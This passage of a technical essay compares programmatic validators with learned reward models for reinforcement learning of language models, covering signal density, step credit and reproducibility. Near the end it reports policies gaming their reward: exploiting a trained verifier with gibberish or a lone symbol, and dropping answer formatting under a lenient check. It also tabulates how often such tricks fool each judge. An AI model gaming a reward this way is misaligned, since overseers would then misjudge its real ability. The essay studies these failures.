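$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ a_0 q & \text{if they fail,} \end{cases} \qquad a_0 + a_1 < 1.$$

The condition on $a_0$ and $a_1$ ensures that every pass scores higher than every failure. Wu and colleagues set $a_0 = 0.15$ and $a_1 = 0$, so all passes score 1 and failures score between −0.15 and 0.15.

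The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The judge's influence therefore stays bounded even when all eight attempts fail and the tests provide no signal. The best failed attempt gets an advantage of at most about 0.17, while a single pass among eight gets 1.

On SWE-bench Verified, BSR raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. Average accuracy also rose in all three settings on two other benchmarks. The gains are small, between 0.75 and 2.6 percentage points, and the reported error ranges cover repeated evaluations of the same trained model, not repeated training runs.

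Two controls make it more likely that the comparisons themselves helped. Random rewards of the same size left accuracy at 30.9%, about the same as with the tests alone. Judging made training take about 20% longer, but 400 steps with the tests alone still gave a worse result than 270 steps with BSR. Ranking the successful attempts as well brought no further improvement.

The policy wasn't an especially reliable judge. Its agreement with a separate language model, Kimi K2.5, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where random guessing would give about 0.5, and later in training it declined somewhat. When judging, the policy also saw a known correct patch for each task, which it didn't see while making its attempts. Part of the gain may come from this extra information and not from the policy's own judgment. In this form, the method needs a worked solution for every training task in addition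 to the tests.

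## Does a validator give a dense enough signal?

A common complaint is that validators return little information for the computation they use. A test suite may run for a minute and produce a single bit. Whether that is enough depends on whether the signal is used to tell candidates apart or to assign credit to the steps within one candidate. A validator that scores programs from 0 to 100 may give nearly all of them different scores without showing which function contains a bug.

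### How often verdicts differ

Suppose each output for a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two outputs make a usable pair only if one passes and the other fails, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. A group of eight outputs contributes nothing to GRPO's update if they all get the same verdict, which has probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

| Pass rate | Share of pairs usable | Average usable pairs out of 28 | Groups of eight with no signal |
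|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 14 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 99% |

The formulas are symmetrical, so a prompt that the policy gets right 90% of the time is as uninformative as one it gets right 10% of the time. Larger groups help, but at $p = 0.01$ a group needs 69 outputs to have an even chance of containing both verdicts. The number of usable pairs depends on the pass rate of each prompt, not on the average. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 50% but there are no usable pairs.

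Turning verdicts into pairs adds no information, because eight pass-or-fail verdicts already determine all 28 pairwise comparisons. A usable pair needs one pass and one fail, so neither DPO nor GRPO gets a training signal from a group whose verdicts are all the same.

Pairing can make fuller use of verdicts that already exist. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani (2026) trained small models to choose among 40 ready-made explanations for a recommendation, each already scored for similarity to a reference text. A ranking method that learned from comparisons across the whole pool chose explanations with an average score of 0.500, while PPO, GRPO and DPO all stayed below 0.477. PPO did worst because it used the score of only one explanation at a time. The ranking method also used a different kind of model, an ensemble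 of decision trees, but a neural network trained to imitate it still reached 0.482. In ordinary GRPO on a language model, every sampled output's score already enters the update, so pairing has no unused scores to draw on.

### Finer grades and their order

A graded validator reduces ties. If an output lands on level $i$ with probability $q_i$, the share of usable pairs is

$$1 - \sum_i q_i^2.$$

Suppose 40% of programs pass no tests, 30% pass a third of them, 20% pass most and 10% pass all. If partial scores count, 70% of random pairs are usable because their two programs score differently, compared with 18% if only a perfect score counts. With partial scores, all eight programs in a group tie less than once in a thousand times.

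But the extra pairs are useful only if the validator ranks them correctly. Selection error counts a tie as half an error, so breaking ties lowers the error only if the finer grade ranks more than half of the tied pairs correctly. In the earlier example with four programs, counting passed tests added two pairs, and both relied on the assumption that a program passing seven tests is closer to correct than one passing none.

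Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested this assumption directly. They trained three models on programming problems, with 16 programs per problem and 768 updates. The reward was either 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests passed. They also repeated the comparison with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over two benchmarks:

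| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, share passed | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

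The graded reward was denser than the all-or-nothing reward. Among groups whose scores weren't all the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of programs scored strictly between 0 and 1. With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the graded reward also led early in training, but the lead then disappeared. With 16 attempts, it finished behind in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and using the graded reward only for the first third of training did about as well as the all-or-nothing reward.

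To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the 16 programs was fully correct. Partial credit should matter most on these problems, because the all-or-nothing reward gives no signal there. They applied one small GRPO update and found that it barely made a known correct solution more likely. Some programs in a group pushed the policy towards the correct solution, others pushed it away, and the effects largely cancelled.

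In one of their examples, the task is to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that multiplied all the entries into one enormous integer passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was much closer to an efficient solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the update favoured the brute-force program.

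A language model then sorted the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those that took an unproductive approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best-scoring unproductive program passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. In 225 of the 392 problems, training made at least one unproductive program more likely and at least one repairable program less likely. The sorting is questionable because it counted a different core algorithm as unproductive, and a different algorithm can also be correct. Even if the sorting is accurate, the pass rate seems to rank failed programs better than chance, but apparently not well enough to improve the final policy.

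Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, separated density from direction in a different task. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries, eight rewrites per question, and compared four kinds of reward:

| Reward | Groups with differing scores | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|---|
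| Answer found or not | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval score in coarse bands | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Continuous score and rubric | about 44% | up to 74.0% |

Searching with the original question also put an answer in the top three 71.9% of the time. So although the continuous score gave GRPO more than six times as many usable groups as the yes-or-no reward, the trained policy did no better than no rewriting. The rubric added hardly any usable groups but improved the result. Its criteria came from experts who graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. A frozen language model applied those criteria during training, so the rubric is a validator, though not a programmatic one.

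Bansal and colleagues also report that 18.34% of groups received no reward under the yes-or-no check. If that check is the one in the table, the policy succeeded with all eight rewrites in about three quarters of groups. Most of the groups that gave no signal would then be ones where the question was too easy, and grading failures more finely can't help with those.

### Tests for single functions

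To assign credit within a candidate, the validator has to check parts of it. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs. A strong language model rewrote a known solution to each problem as several functions and wrote unit tests for each function, keeping only tests the known solution passed. The policy then received the function headers and filled in the bodies. To test one of the policy's functions, the researchers inserted it into the known solution, so mistakes elsewhere in the policy's program couldn't affect the result.

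They trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from single outputs labelled good or bad instead of pairs. An extra term in the loss applies the same idea to each function. If a program fails because of its fourth function, ordinary KTO makes the whole text less likely, while the extra term makes the three correct functions more likely.

The labels are good at locating faults. When the researchers replaced the functions that had failed their tests with correct versions, 74.9% of the failed programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. A language-model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, and training on its labels made the policy worse.

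The gains in coding ability are much less impressive. On BigCodeBench Hard, using function labels instead of whole-program labels raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 6.1% to 6.8%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to 12.8%. Nechnech and colleagues describe these as relative improvements of 11.5% and 11.3%, but the benchmark has 148 tasks, so the smaller model solved one more task and the larger model two more. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model's score rose from 11.6% to 12.7%. The advantage on both benchmarks held across three training seeds.

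The gain may not have come from locating errors, either. Some programs passed the original test suite even though one of their functions failed the new tests for that function, usually because the new tests covered cases the original suite had missed. When the researchers ignored the labels that contradicted the whole-program verdict, the improvement on BigCodeBench Hard disappeared. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from more thorough testing, which would also improve a whole-program validator.

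### Comparing the steps of one trajectory

When every step of a trajectory has a score, the steps can be compared with one another. *POLO* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to drug design, where a language model modifies a starting molecule over several turns, usually up to five. After each turn, a program scores the new molecule's properties, and the model receives that score before its next attempt.

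POLO trains on the total reward of the trajectory with PPO and adds a DPO-like loss over pairs of turns. A trajectory of $T$ turns has up to $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, or ten for five turns, and they require no further scoring. As with groups of outputs, the ten pairs contain no information beyond the five scores, but they preserve information about which turn helped, which is lost when the scores are added together.

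With 500 evaluations per starting molecule, POLO met the target for a single property in 84% of cases on average, compared with 36% for the best competing method. It met the targets for several properties at once in 50% of cases. The gap with competing methods overstates the benefit of the preference loss, because POLO had already trained on each task, whereas some competitors started from scratch with every molecule. In a more informative ablation, removing either the comparisons between turns or the trajectory reward lowered success by 10% to 25%, so the comparisons did contribute.

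DPO's justification doesn't apply to this method, though. In DPO, the term $Z(x)$ cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt, but two turns of one trajectory follow different histories, so their terms don't cancel. The loss can therefore change the policy merely because one history was more promising than the other. The ablation suggests that this is tolerable in practice, at least for short trajectories.

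### What step credit costs

In most tasks, no program can score an unfinished answer. A standard solution is to have the policy finish the answer several times and measure how often the validator accepts the result. If the validator accepts one in four continuations from the start of a paragraph and three in four from its end, the paragraph gets a credit of 0.5. This credit, called a Monte-Carlo reward, needs no reward model but takes a lot of computation.

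In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether dense rewards justify the extra tokens they use. They trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, in 1,668 runs, and fixed the main comparisons and hypotheses of each study before running it. To compute the Monte-Carlo reward, they cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point, or 20 per solution. These continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the Monte-Carlo version made 50.

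On the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens. Token counts slightly overstate the extra computation, because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and never has to train on them. After the same training time, the Monte-Carlo reward was still 7.8 points behind.

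Singh and colleagues then tried to make the step credit cheaper, with fewer continuations or with a learned critic. The critic is a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal activations, either to credit each segment with the change in predicted success or to serve as a baseline for the final reward. These are the differences from ordinary GRPO on new training seeds, in percentage points:

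| Source of step credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The size of the deficit depends on the set-up. The limit of 380 tokens per solution cut off 73% of the model's first attempts. With a limit of 768 tokens, the version with four continuations was only 6.6 points behind at equal tokens. In a further study with the longer limit, four variants trained for at least as long as ordinary GRPO, but none beat it. The two closest were 1.1 points behind. One of these was the version with a single continuation, and its difference from GRPO could be due to chance.

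The study also casts doubt on the shortcut of vetting a reward by checking whether its update points in the direction that raises accuracy. The Monte-Carlo reward passed this test easily, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to an independent estimate of that direction. But in a separate set of runs with equal numbers of updates, giving it a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points relative to ordinary GRPO, even though its direction remained almost perfectly aligned. Evidently, a correct step signal can still lower accuracy if it is weighted too heavily.

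### Choosing better prompts

Ties are least likely on prompts that the policy solves about half of the time, since $2p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so computation may be better used to find such prompts. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts for each update and predicted the policy's chance of success on each from its internal activations. They then trained on the six prompts with predictions nearest one half, plus two random prompts. The prediction step takes one pass over the prompts and generates no text.

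Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B with equal tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 points with equal training time. These gains also appeared on 1,543 problems that earlier studies hadn't used, and choosing at random from the same 24 candidates didn't reproduce them. Dynamic sampling, which generates answers first and then discards the groups that all agreed, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points because the discarded answers used up the budget.

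GRPO needs groups with both right and wrong answers to learn, but the number of these groups didn't explain the accuracy gains. Prompt selection increased their share by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the default learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of those settings. It tended to rise where the policy was likely to fail most of the candidate prompts, so that aiming for a success rate of 0.5 meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted five of six later tests. In two of those, aiming for 0.25 instead removed the gain.

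The gains are also small enough for ordinary tuning to match. Doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B worked as well as selecting prompts, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting with a high learning rate and then lowering it came within half a point. When Qwen3-0.6B was trained for twice as long, most of the advantage of selecting prompts disappeared.

A flaw in the validator could have distorted all of these comparisons. The default check looked for a boxed answer, as the prompt requested, but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. In some runs, the policy gradually stopped boxing its answers because this didn't lower its reward. In the worst-affected study, 49 of 408 evaluations showed accuracy more than ten points higher under the lenient check than under a strict one. Retraining with the strict check removed the problem in all 2,196 evaluations without lowering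 accuracy. Anyone comparing two rewards therefore needs to fix the validator first, because otherwise part of the difference may only be in formatting.

These results come from small models, short training runs and mathematics, and all the matched-compute tests of step credit used Qwen models. They mainly cover step rewards that estimate the value of an unfinished answer by sampling. Singh and colleagues adapted published methods to their own set-up instead of reproducing them exactly, so a better design might still justify its extra compute.

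### Step credit that comes with the verdict

The compute argument is much weaker when the validator produces the finer signal anyway. A test suite that runs every test already has the pass count. Stopping at the first failure could save some time, but getting the full count doesn't require generating any more text. A simulator that checks whether a gripper is close enough has already calculated the distance.

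Proof checkers can also give credit for individual steps. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and the checker reports where an error occurs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds this information to GRPO. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and those after it score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual advantage at the tactic's first token. That token normally names the tactic and so determines what the step does.

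If one proof in eight succeeds, the added terms are +0.875 for its tactics, −0.175 for the sound tactics in failed proofs, and −0.225 from the first error onwards. If all eight fail, the terms are −0.05 for the sound tactics and −0.1 from the first error onwards, so the group still produces an update, whereas ordinary GRPO would produce none. Lean has to check every proof anyway, and the sorting and scoring add almost no computation.

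Training on both the tactic scores and the final verdict raised one 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, about twice the improvement from ordinary GRPO. Training on the tactic scores alone gave 56.8%, so they were useful only alongside the final verdict. On a second benchmark, ProofNet, the combined method raised the success rate from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but made no difference with 64.

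Most of Kim and Yun's improvement on MiniF2F didn't depend on locating the error in a failed proof, although they attribute the improvement to finer credit assignment. In one of their controls, every tactic in a failed proof received the same penalty, wherever the error was, and the result was still 58.7%. Most of the gain may have come from the updates on groups in which every proof failed. On ProofNet, distinguishing sound tactics from faulty ones did seem to matter, since removing that distinction lowered the result by about one point.

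Lean also doesn't report an error when a tactic is sound but leads nowhere, so its verdict on a step doesn't measure progress. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a reward based on the number of tactics did slightly better than one based only on success or failure. Two others did slightly worse, including one that tried to measure progress by comparing the open goals before and after each tactic.

Sparse feedback is therefore a weaker objection to validators than it first appears, because validators can often provide graded scores and error locations with little extra work. A learned score such as SWE-RM's is worth adding only if it ranks failures better than those grades do, and it requires a forward pass through a large model for every attempt. But a validator's grades can still be misleading, as the pass rate was for Li and colleagues. Developers can check for this before training by correcting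 the parts of failed outputs that the validator marked as faulty and counting how many outputs then pass, much as Nechnech and colleagues did in their repair test.

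## Is a validator's signal more reproducible?

Validators have a real advantage over learned reward models in that another team can rebuild the check and a person can find out why it gave a verdict. They have a much smaller advantage in giving the same verdict on the same input every time, and perhaps none in making a repeated training run end in the same place. Advocates of validators often mix up these four kinds of reproducibility when they say that a validator's signal is reproducible, unlike a reward model's.

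### Scoring the same input twice

A proof checker applies fixed rules, so it normally gives a proof the same verdict every time. But a typical reward model is just as consistent, because its weights don't change after training and computing a score involves no random choices. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a single run for the reward model ArmoRM because its scores are deterministic. The paper's own model draws random samples to compute a score, but its benchmark average of 65.9 had a standard deviation of only 0.18 across ten random seeds.

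The arithmetic has to stay fixed too. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of graphics processor and on how many texts it handles at once (the batch size). A reward model's score then changes in its last digits, which matters only if two candidates have nearly equal scores. A frozen language model that writes out its reasoning before judging is more sensitive to these differences, because one changed token can alter all the text after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared outputs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs differed even when the model always chose the most probable token, though higher numerical precision greatly reduced the differences.

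Programmatic validators vary for other reasons. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the clock or a network connection. Suppose a suite has 100 tests and each fails by accident once in a thousand runs. The suite then rejects a correct program 9.5% of the time. If it tests two correct programs, one passes and the other fails about 17% of the time. In those cases, DPO trains on a preference between two equally good programs.

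Well-maintained test suites can be much steadier. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference fixes for more than a hundred SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each, and every run passed. That suggests these fixes fail by accident less than about 1% of the time on average, at least on one set-up.

Time limits can also make a validator's results vary between runs. A program that takes 9.9 seconds on an idle computer passes a ten-second limit there but may fail it on a busy one. Under TLA-Prover's scheme, a specification that earns gold on one computer could earn silver on a slower one.

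Noise is hardest to avoid when the running time is the score. In *SkelDPO*, Yu (2026) built DPO pairs from fast and slow programs that all gave correct answers. Yu ran each program 50 times and counted its timing as stable if the standard deviation was below 1% of the mean. Programs that stayed above that threshold after retries were excluded. The whole measurement ran in five separate processes, although the paper then describes an average over ten rounds. For each problem, the five fastest programs counted as efficient and the five slowest as inefficient.

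This strict threshold allows a standard deviation of 0.03 milliseconds for a program that takes 3 milliseconds, and averaging 50 independent runs would reduce the error to about 0.004 milliseconds. But precise timing doesn't make a small difference meaningful. If a problem has exactly ten correct programs, the fifth and sixth fastest go into opposite groups however close their times are, and their order might reverse on another processor. Small differences are probably common, since most of the 300 correct programs that Yu timed for one problem were less than 1.5 times as fast as the slowest.

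### When the order of the candidates matters

A deterministic judge that sees several candidates at once can still make arbitrary choices, because its answer may depend on the order in which they appear. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen vision-language model groups of eight images made from the same prompt and asked it to pick the best. Reordering the same eight images changed the pick in 62.5% of 128 groups. Random picking would have changed it in 87.5%. In 89% of groups, the new order also changed the sign of at least one image's GRPO advantage, so training would have encouraged that image under one order and discouraged it under the other.

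The researchers tried several ways of putting the question to the same judge. The last column shows how much of the best possible improvement each one achieved when choosing among eight images, according to a separate preference model:

| How the judge sees the images | Questions per group | Pick changes after reordering | Share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | 1 | 62.5% | 47.5% |
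| All eight, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 58.0% |
| In pairs, one order each | 28 | 48.4% | 47.7% |
| In pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 15.6% | 56.1% |
| In pairs, both orders, adding the margins (Swap-Pair) | 56 | 0% | 64.2% |
| One at a time | 8 | 0% | 43.1% |

Chang and colleagues' method, Swap-Pair, adds the judge's log-odds from the two orders of each image pair, so a constant bias towards the image shown first cancels out. Rating images one at a time was equally stable but picked worse images than the other five methods, because scores from one to ten were too coarse to separate similar images. Test suites and most reward models also score each candidate separately, so they don't have this order bias.

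### Rebuilding the check

Anyone can copy a reward model whose weights are public, and this may be easier than reconstructing a test environment. But a team that has only the data and the training recipe has to fit the model again, which gives a different one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in an early study, *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fitted each copy to the same preference data five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models' accuracy varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs for a dialogue or summarization prompt, they disagreed more than half the time. The reward models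 disagreed even more when a policy trained against one of them started to produce unfamiliar text.

Those reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, but later work shows that the problem persists. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and got widely different scores for one short answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, since Bradley–Terry lets each model shift all its scores for a prompt by a constant.

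*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports more favourable results. Over five seeds, a reward model's average score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.011. On the part of the benchmark that tests how the model handles nearly equal answers, the standard deviation was 0.072. When the researchers repeated the training with one fixed seed, these fell to 0.004 and 0.008. Publishing the seed therefore makes a reward model much easier to rebuild, but it doesn't make the model's close decisions less arbitrary, since another seed would have been just as good a choice.

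A validator has no weights to retrain, but a description of what it checks isn't enough to reproduce it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares two evaluators for the same programming tasks. The evaluator from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, requires a program's output to match the expected output exactly. The paper's own MicroCoder-Evaluator tries six or seven kinds of comparison, ignores differences in spacing, converts between lists and similar types, and allows small numerical errors. The paper reports that MicroCoder-Evaluator is about 25% more accurate.

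With the tolerant evaluator, training reward was higher, and test accuracy rose faster and further, especially early on. The paper shows this in graphs but doesn't give the size of the effect in the text. Higher reward alone isn't evidence of a better evaluator, because any more lenient check would raise it. An evaluator can also be too tolerant, as it was when a lenient answer check let policies stop boxing their answers. MicroCoder-Evaluator compares numbers with NumPy's `allclose`, which treats 1,000,001 as equal to 1,000,000 at its default settings. That tolerance is sensible for a physical measurement but wrong for a counting problem.

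Using an old version of a check can change even more verdicts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studied a program that allows or blocks requests according to a list of rules, and which could be run on all 124,416 possible inputs. Removing the most important rule changed 10.1% of the decisions, and removing the least important changed 2.3%. Two teams using versions of this validator that differ by one rule could therefore disagree on thousands of inputs.

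Code benchmarks show how much a team has to package. Each task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) includes the instructions, a container image with the project at a fixed revision, a reference fix, the hidden tests, a list of which tests count, and a program that runs them and reads the output. Even so, its makers had to repair 40 of the images from the original version. To make a validator repeatable, its publisher should fix at least these things:

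- Version: the exact code, tests, rules and reference answers.
- Environment: the operating system and libraries, plus the hardware for timing and the numerical precision for neural judges.
- Seeds: the random numbers behind simulations, generated tests and sampled judgments, and the order in which a judge sees the candidates.
- Time limits: how long each check may run, on what machine, and which verdict a timeout produces.
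- Parsing: how the validator finds the answer and how much numerical error it accepts.
- Tie rule: when two scores count as equal, and whether training drops the pair or breaks the tie.

### Reading a verdict

When a patch fails a test suite, the log shows which test failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a Python code checker. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. Anyone who reads the log can see why the patch failed and why the verdict is unfair. A reward model would return only a low score, which wouldn't show whether the cause was a bug or the style of the code.

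A language model can write a reason for its verdict, but that reason may not be what determined the verdict. Asking for reasons also creates practical problems. When the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, about 20,000 of 486,000 replies didn't follow the required format. Versions with reasoning also took about 15 times as long as the version the researchers adopted, which read the score directly from the judge's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5.

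Readable rules are less helpful for finding what is missing. The program that lacked one of its access rules could still output a clear reason for every decision. Arunkumar and colleagues found its mistakes by comparing it with the complete version, which most developers don't have. An outsider can still examine a test line by line, correct it and rerun it, which nobody can do with a reward model's parameters.

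### Repeating a training run

An exact validator doesn't make training repeatable, because the policy learns from outputs it samples at random. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times with GRPO. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, which a program can check exactly. After 300 steps, the runs solved between 34% and 49% of problems.

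The researchers also measured how often the model reported its failed attempts as failures. The reward did not depend on this behaviour, and the rate ranged from 26% to 90%. In runs with another small model, it ranged from 7% to 90%, while the share of problems solved stayed between 38% and 49%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, both rates varied more widely, so the contrast between them was less clear.

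Rounding differences alone can change the result of a training run. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces, which would make no difference if arithmetic were exact. Yet the rate at which the model admitted failure ranged from 19% to 85% across six configurations. Five repetitions of one configuration, however, matched bit for bit. A team can therefore reproduce a run exactly by fixing every detail, but doing so doesn't show how the same recipe would turn out on another machine.

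Behaviour seems to vary most across runs when training doesn't specify it. The researchers included the phrase "Thanks for the question" in the initial training data without a rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Penalising drift from the reference policy on failed answers also made admissions of failure more consistent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved a smaller share of problems. Many GRPO set-ups have no reference-policy penalty, so they may be less consistent.

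Some apparent differences between runs come from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers to each, and compared the resulting lists. Lists from two evaluations of the same trained model had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical, and lists from models trained with different seeds had a similarity of 0.75. About four fifths of the disagreement between seeds would therefore have appeared without retraining.

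Training on learned rewards or a judge's preferences can be quite repeatable. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trained an image-editing model three times against one fixed reward model, and the gains on two benchmarks were 0.95 ± 0.06 and 0.48 ± 0.04. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, five DPO runs on fixed preference data had a standard deviation of 0.003 in their average score. These experiments differ too much from Feng's for a direct comparison, and average scores can hide large changes in particular behaviours, but the results give no reason to think that validators make training more repeatable.

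The training method may matter more for reproducibility than where the verdicts come from. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the random seed, although its effect on later GRPO training varied. DPO is probably less sensitive because training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't depend on new random outputs. A validator still removes one source of variation, because a team that refits its reward model before every run trains each policy on a slightly different reward.

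### The same wrong verdict every time

Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, but not a mistake the check makes every time. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one dataset, usually because the format differed from the reference answer. For example, a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and gave answers the rules didn't cover.

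Huang and colleagues then added a small language model to recheck answers the rules had rejected. With a frozen model in this role, the policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.1 to 58.3. A rule-based checker produced those scores, so they were subject to the same errors. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead, the average rose less, from 58.4 to 60.4.

Training this second judge on verification examples made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but after about 450 training iterations the policy learned to fool it with a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The reward jumped while the policy's real accuracy collapsed. As with the two reward models that chose equally well among finished attempts, the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how well it would work in training.

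The researchers also measured how often wrong answers with particular tricks fooled each judge, using about 471 problems:

| Judge | Opening claim that the answer is correct | Fake explanation | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, frozen | 20.8% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, frozen | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same DeepSeek model after verification training | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
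| General-Verifier, trained | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B, trained | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The xVerify models, learned judges that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted nearly every trick. But a judge that does well on such tests may still be exploitable in training. Verification training halved the DeepSeek model's error rate on gibberish, yet the policy still learned to exploit gibberish.

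Test suites for code can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that required a particular implementation (35.5%) or checked for behaviour missing from the task description (18.8%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a later review found flaws in roughly 30% of its tasks, as The Decoder reported.

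The same benchmark also accepts wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests and ran them on patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 agents changed rank. So a leaderboard can rank policies in the same order every time even when that order is wrong.

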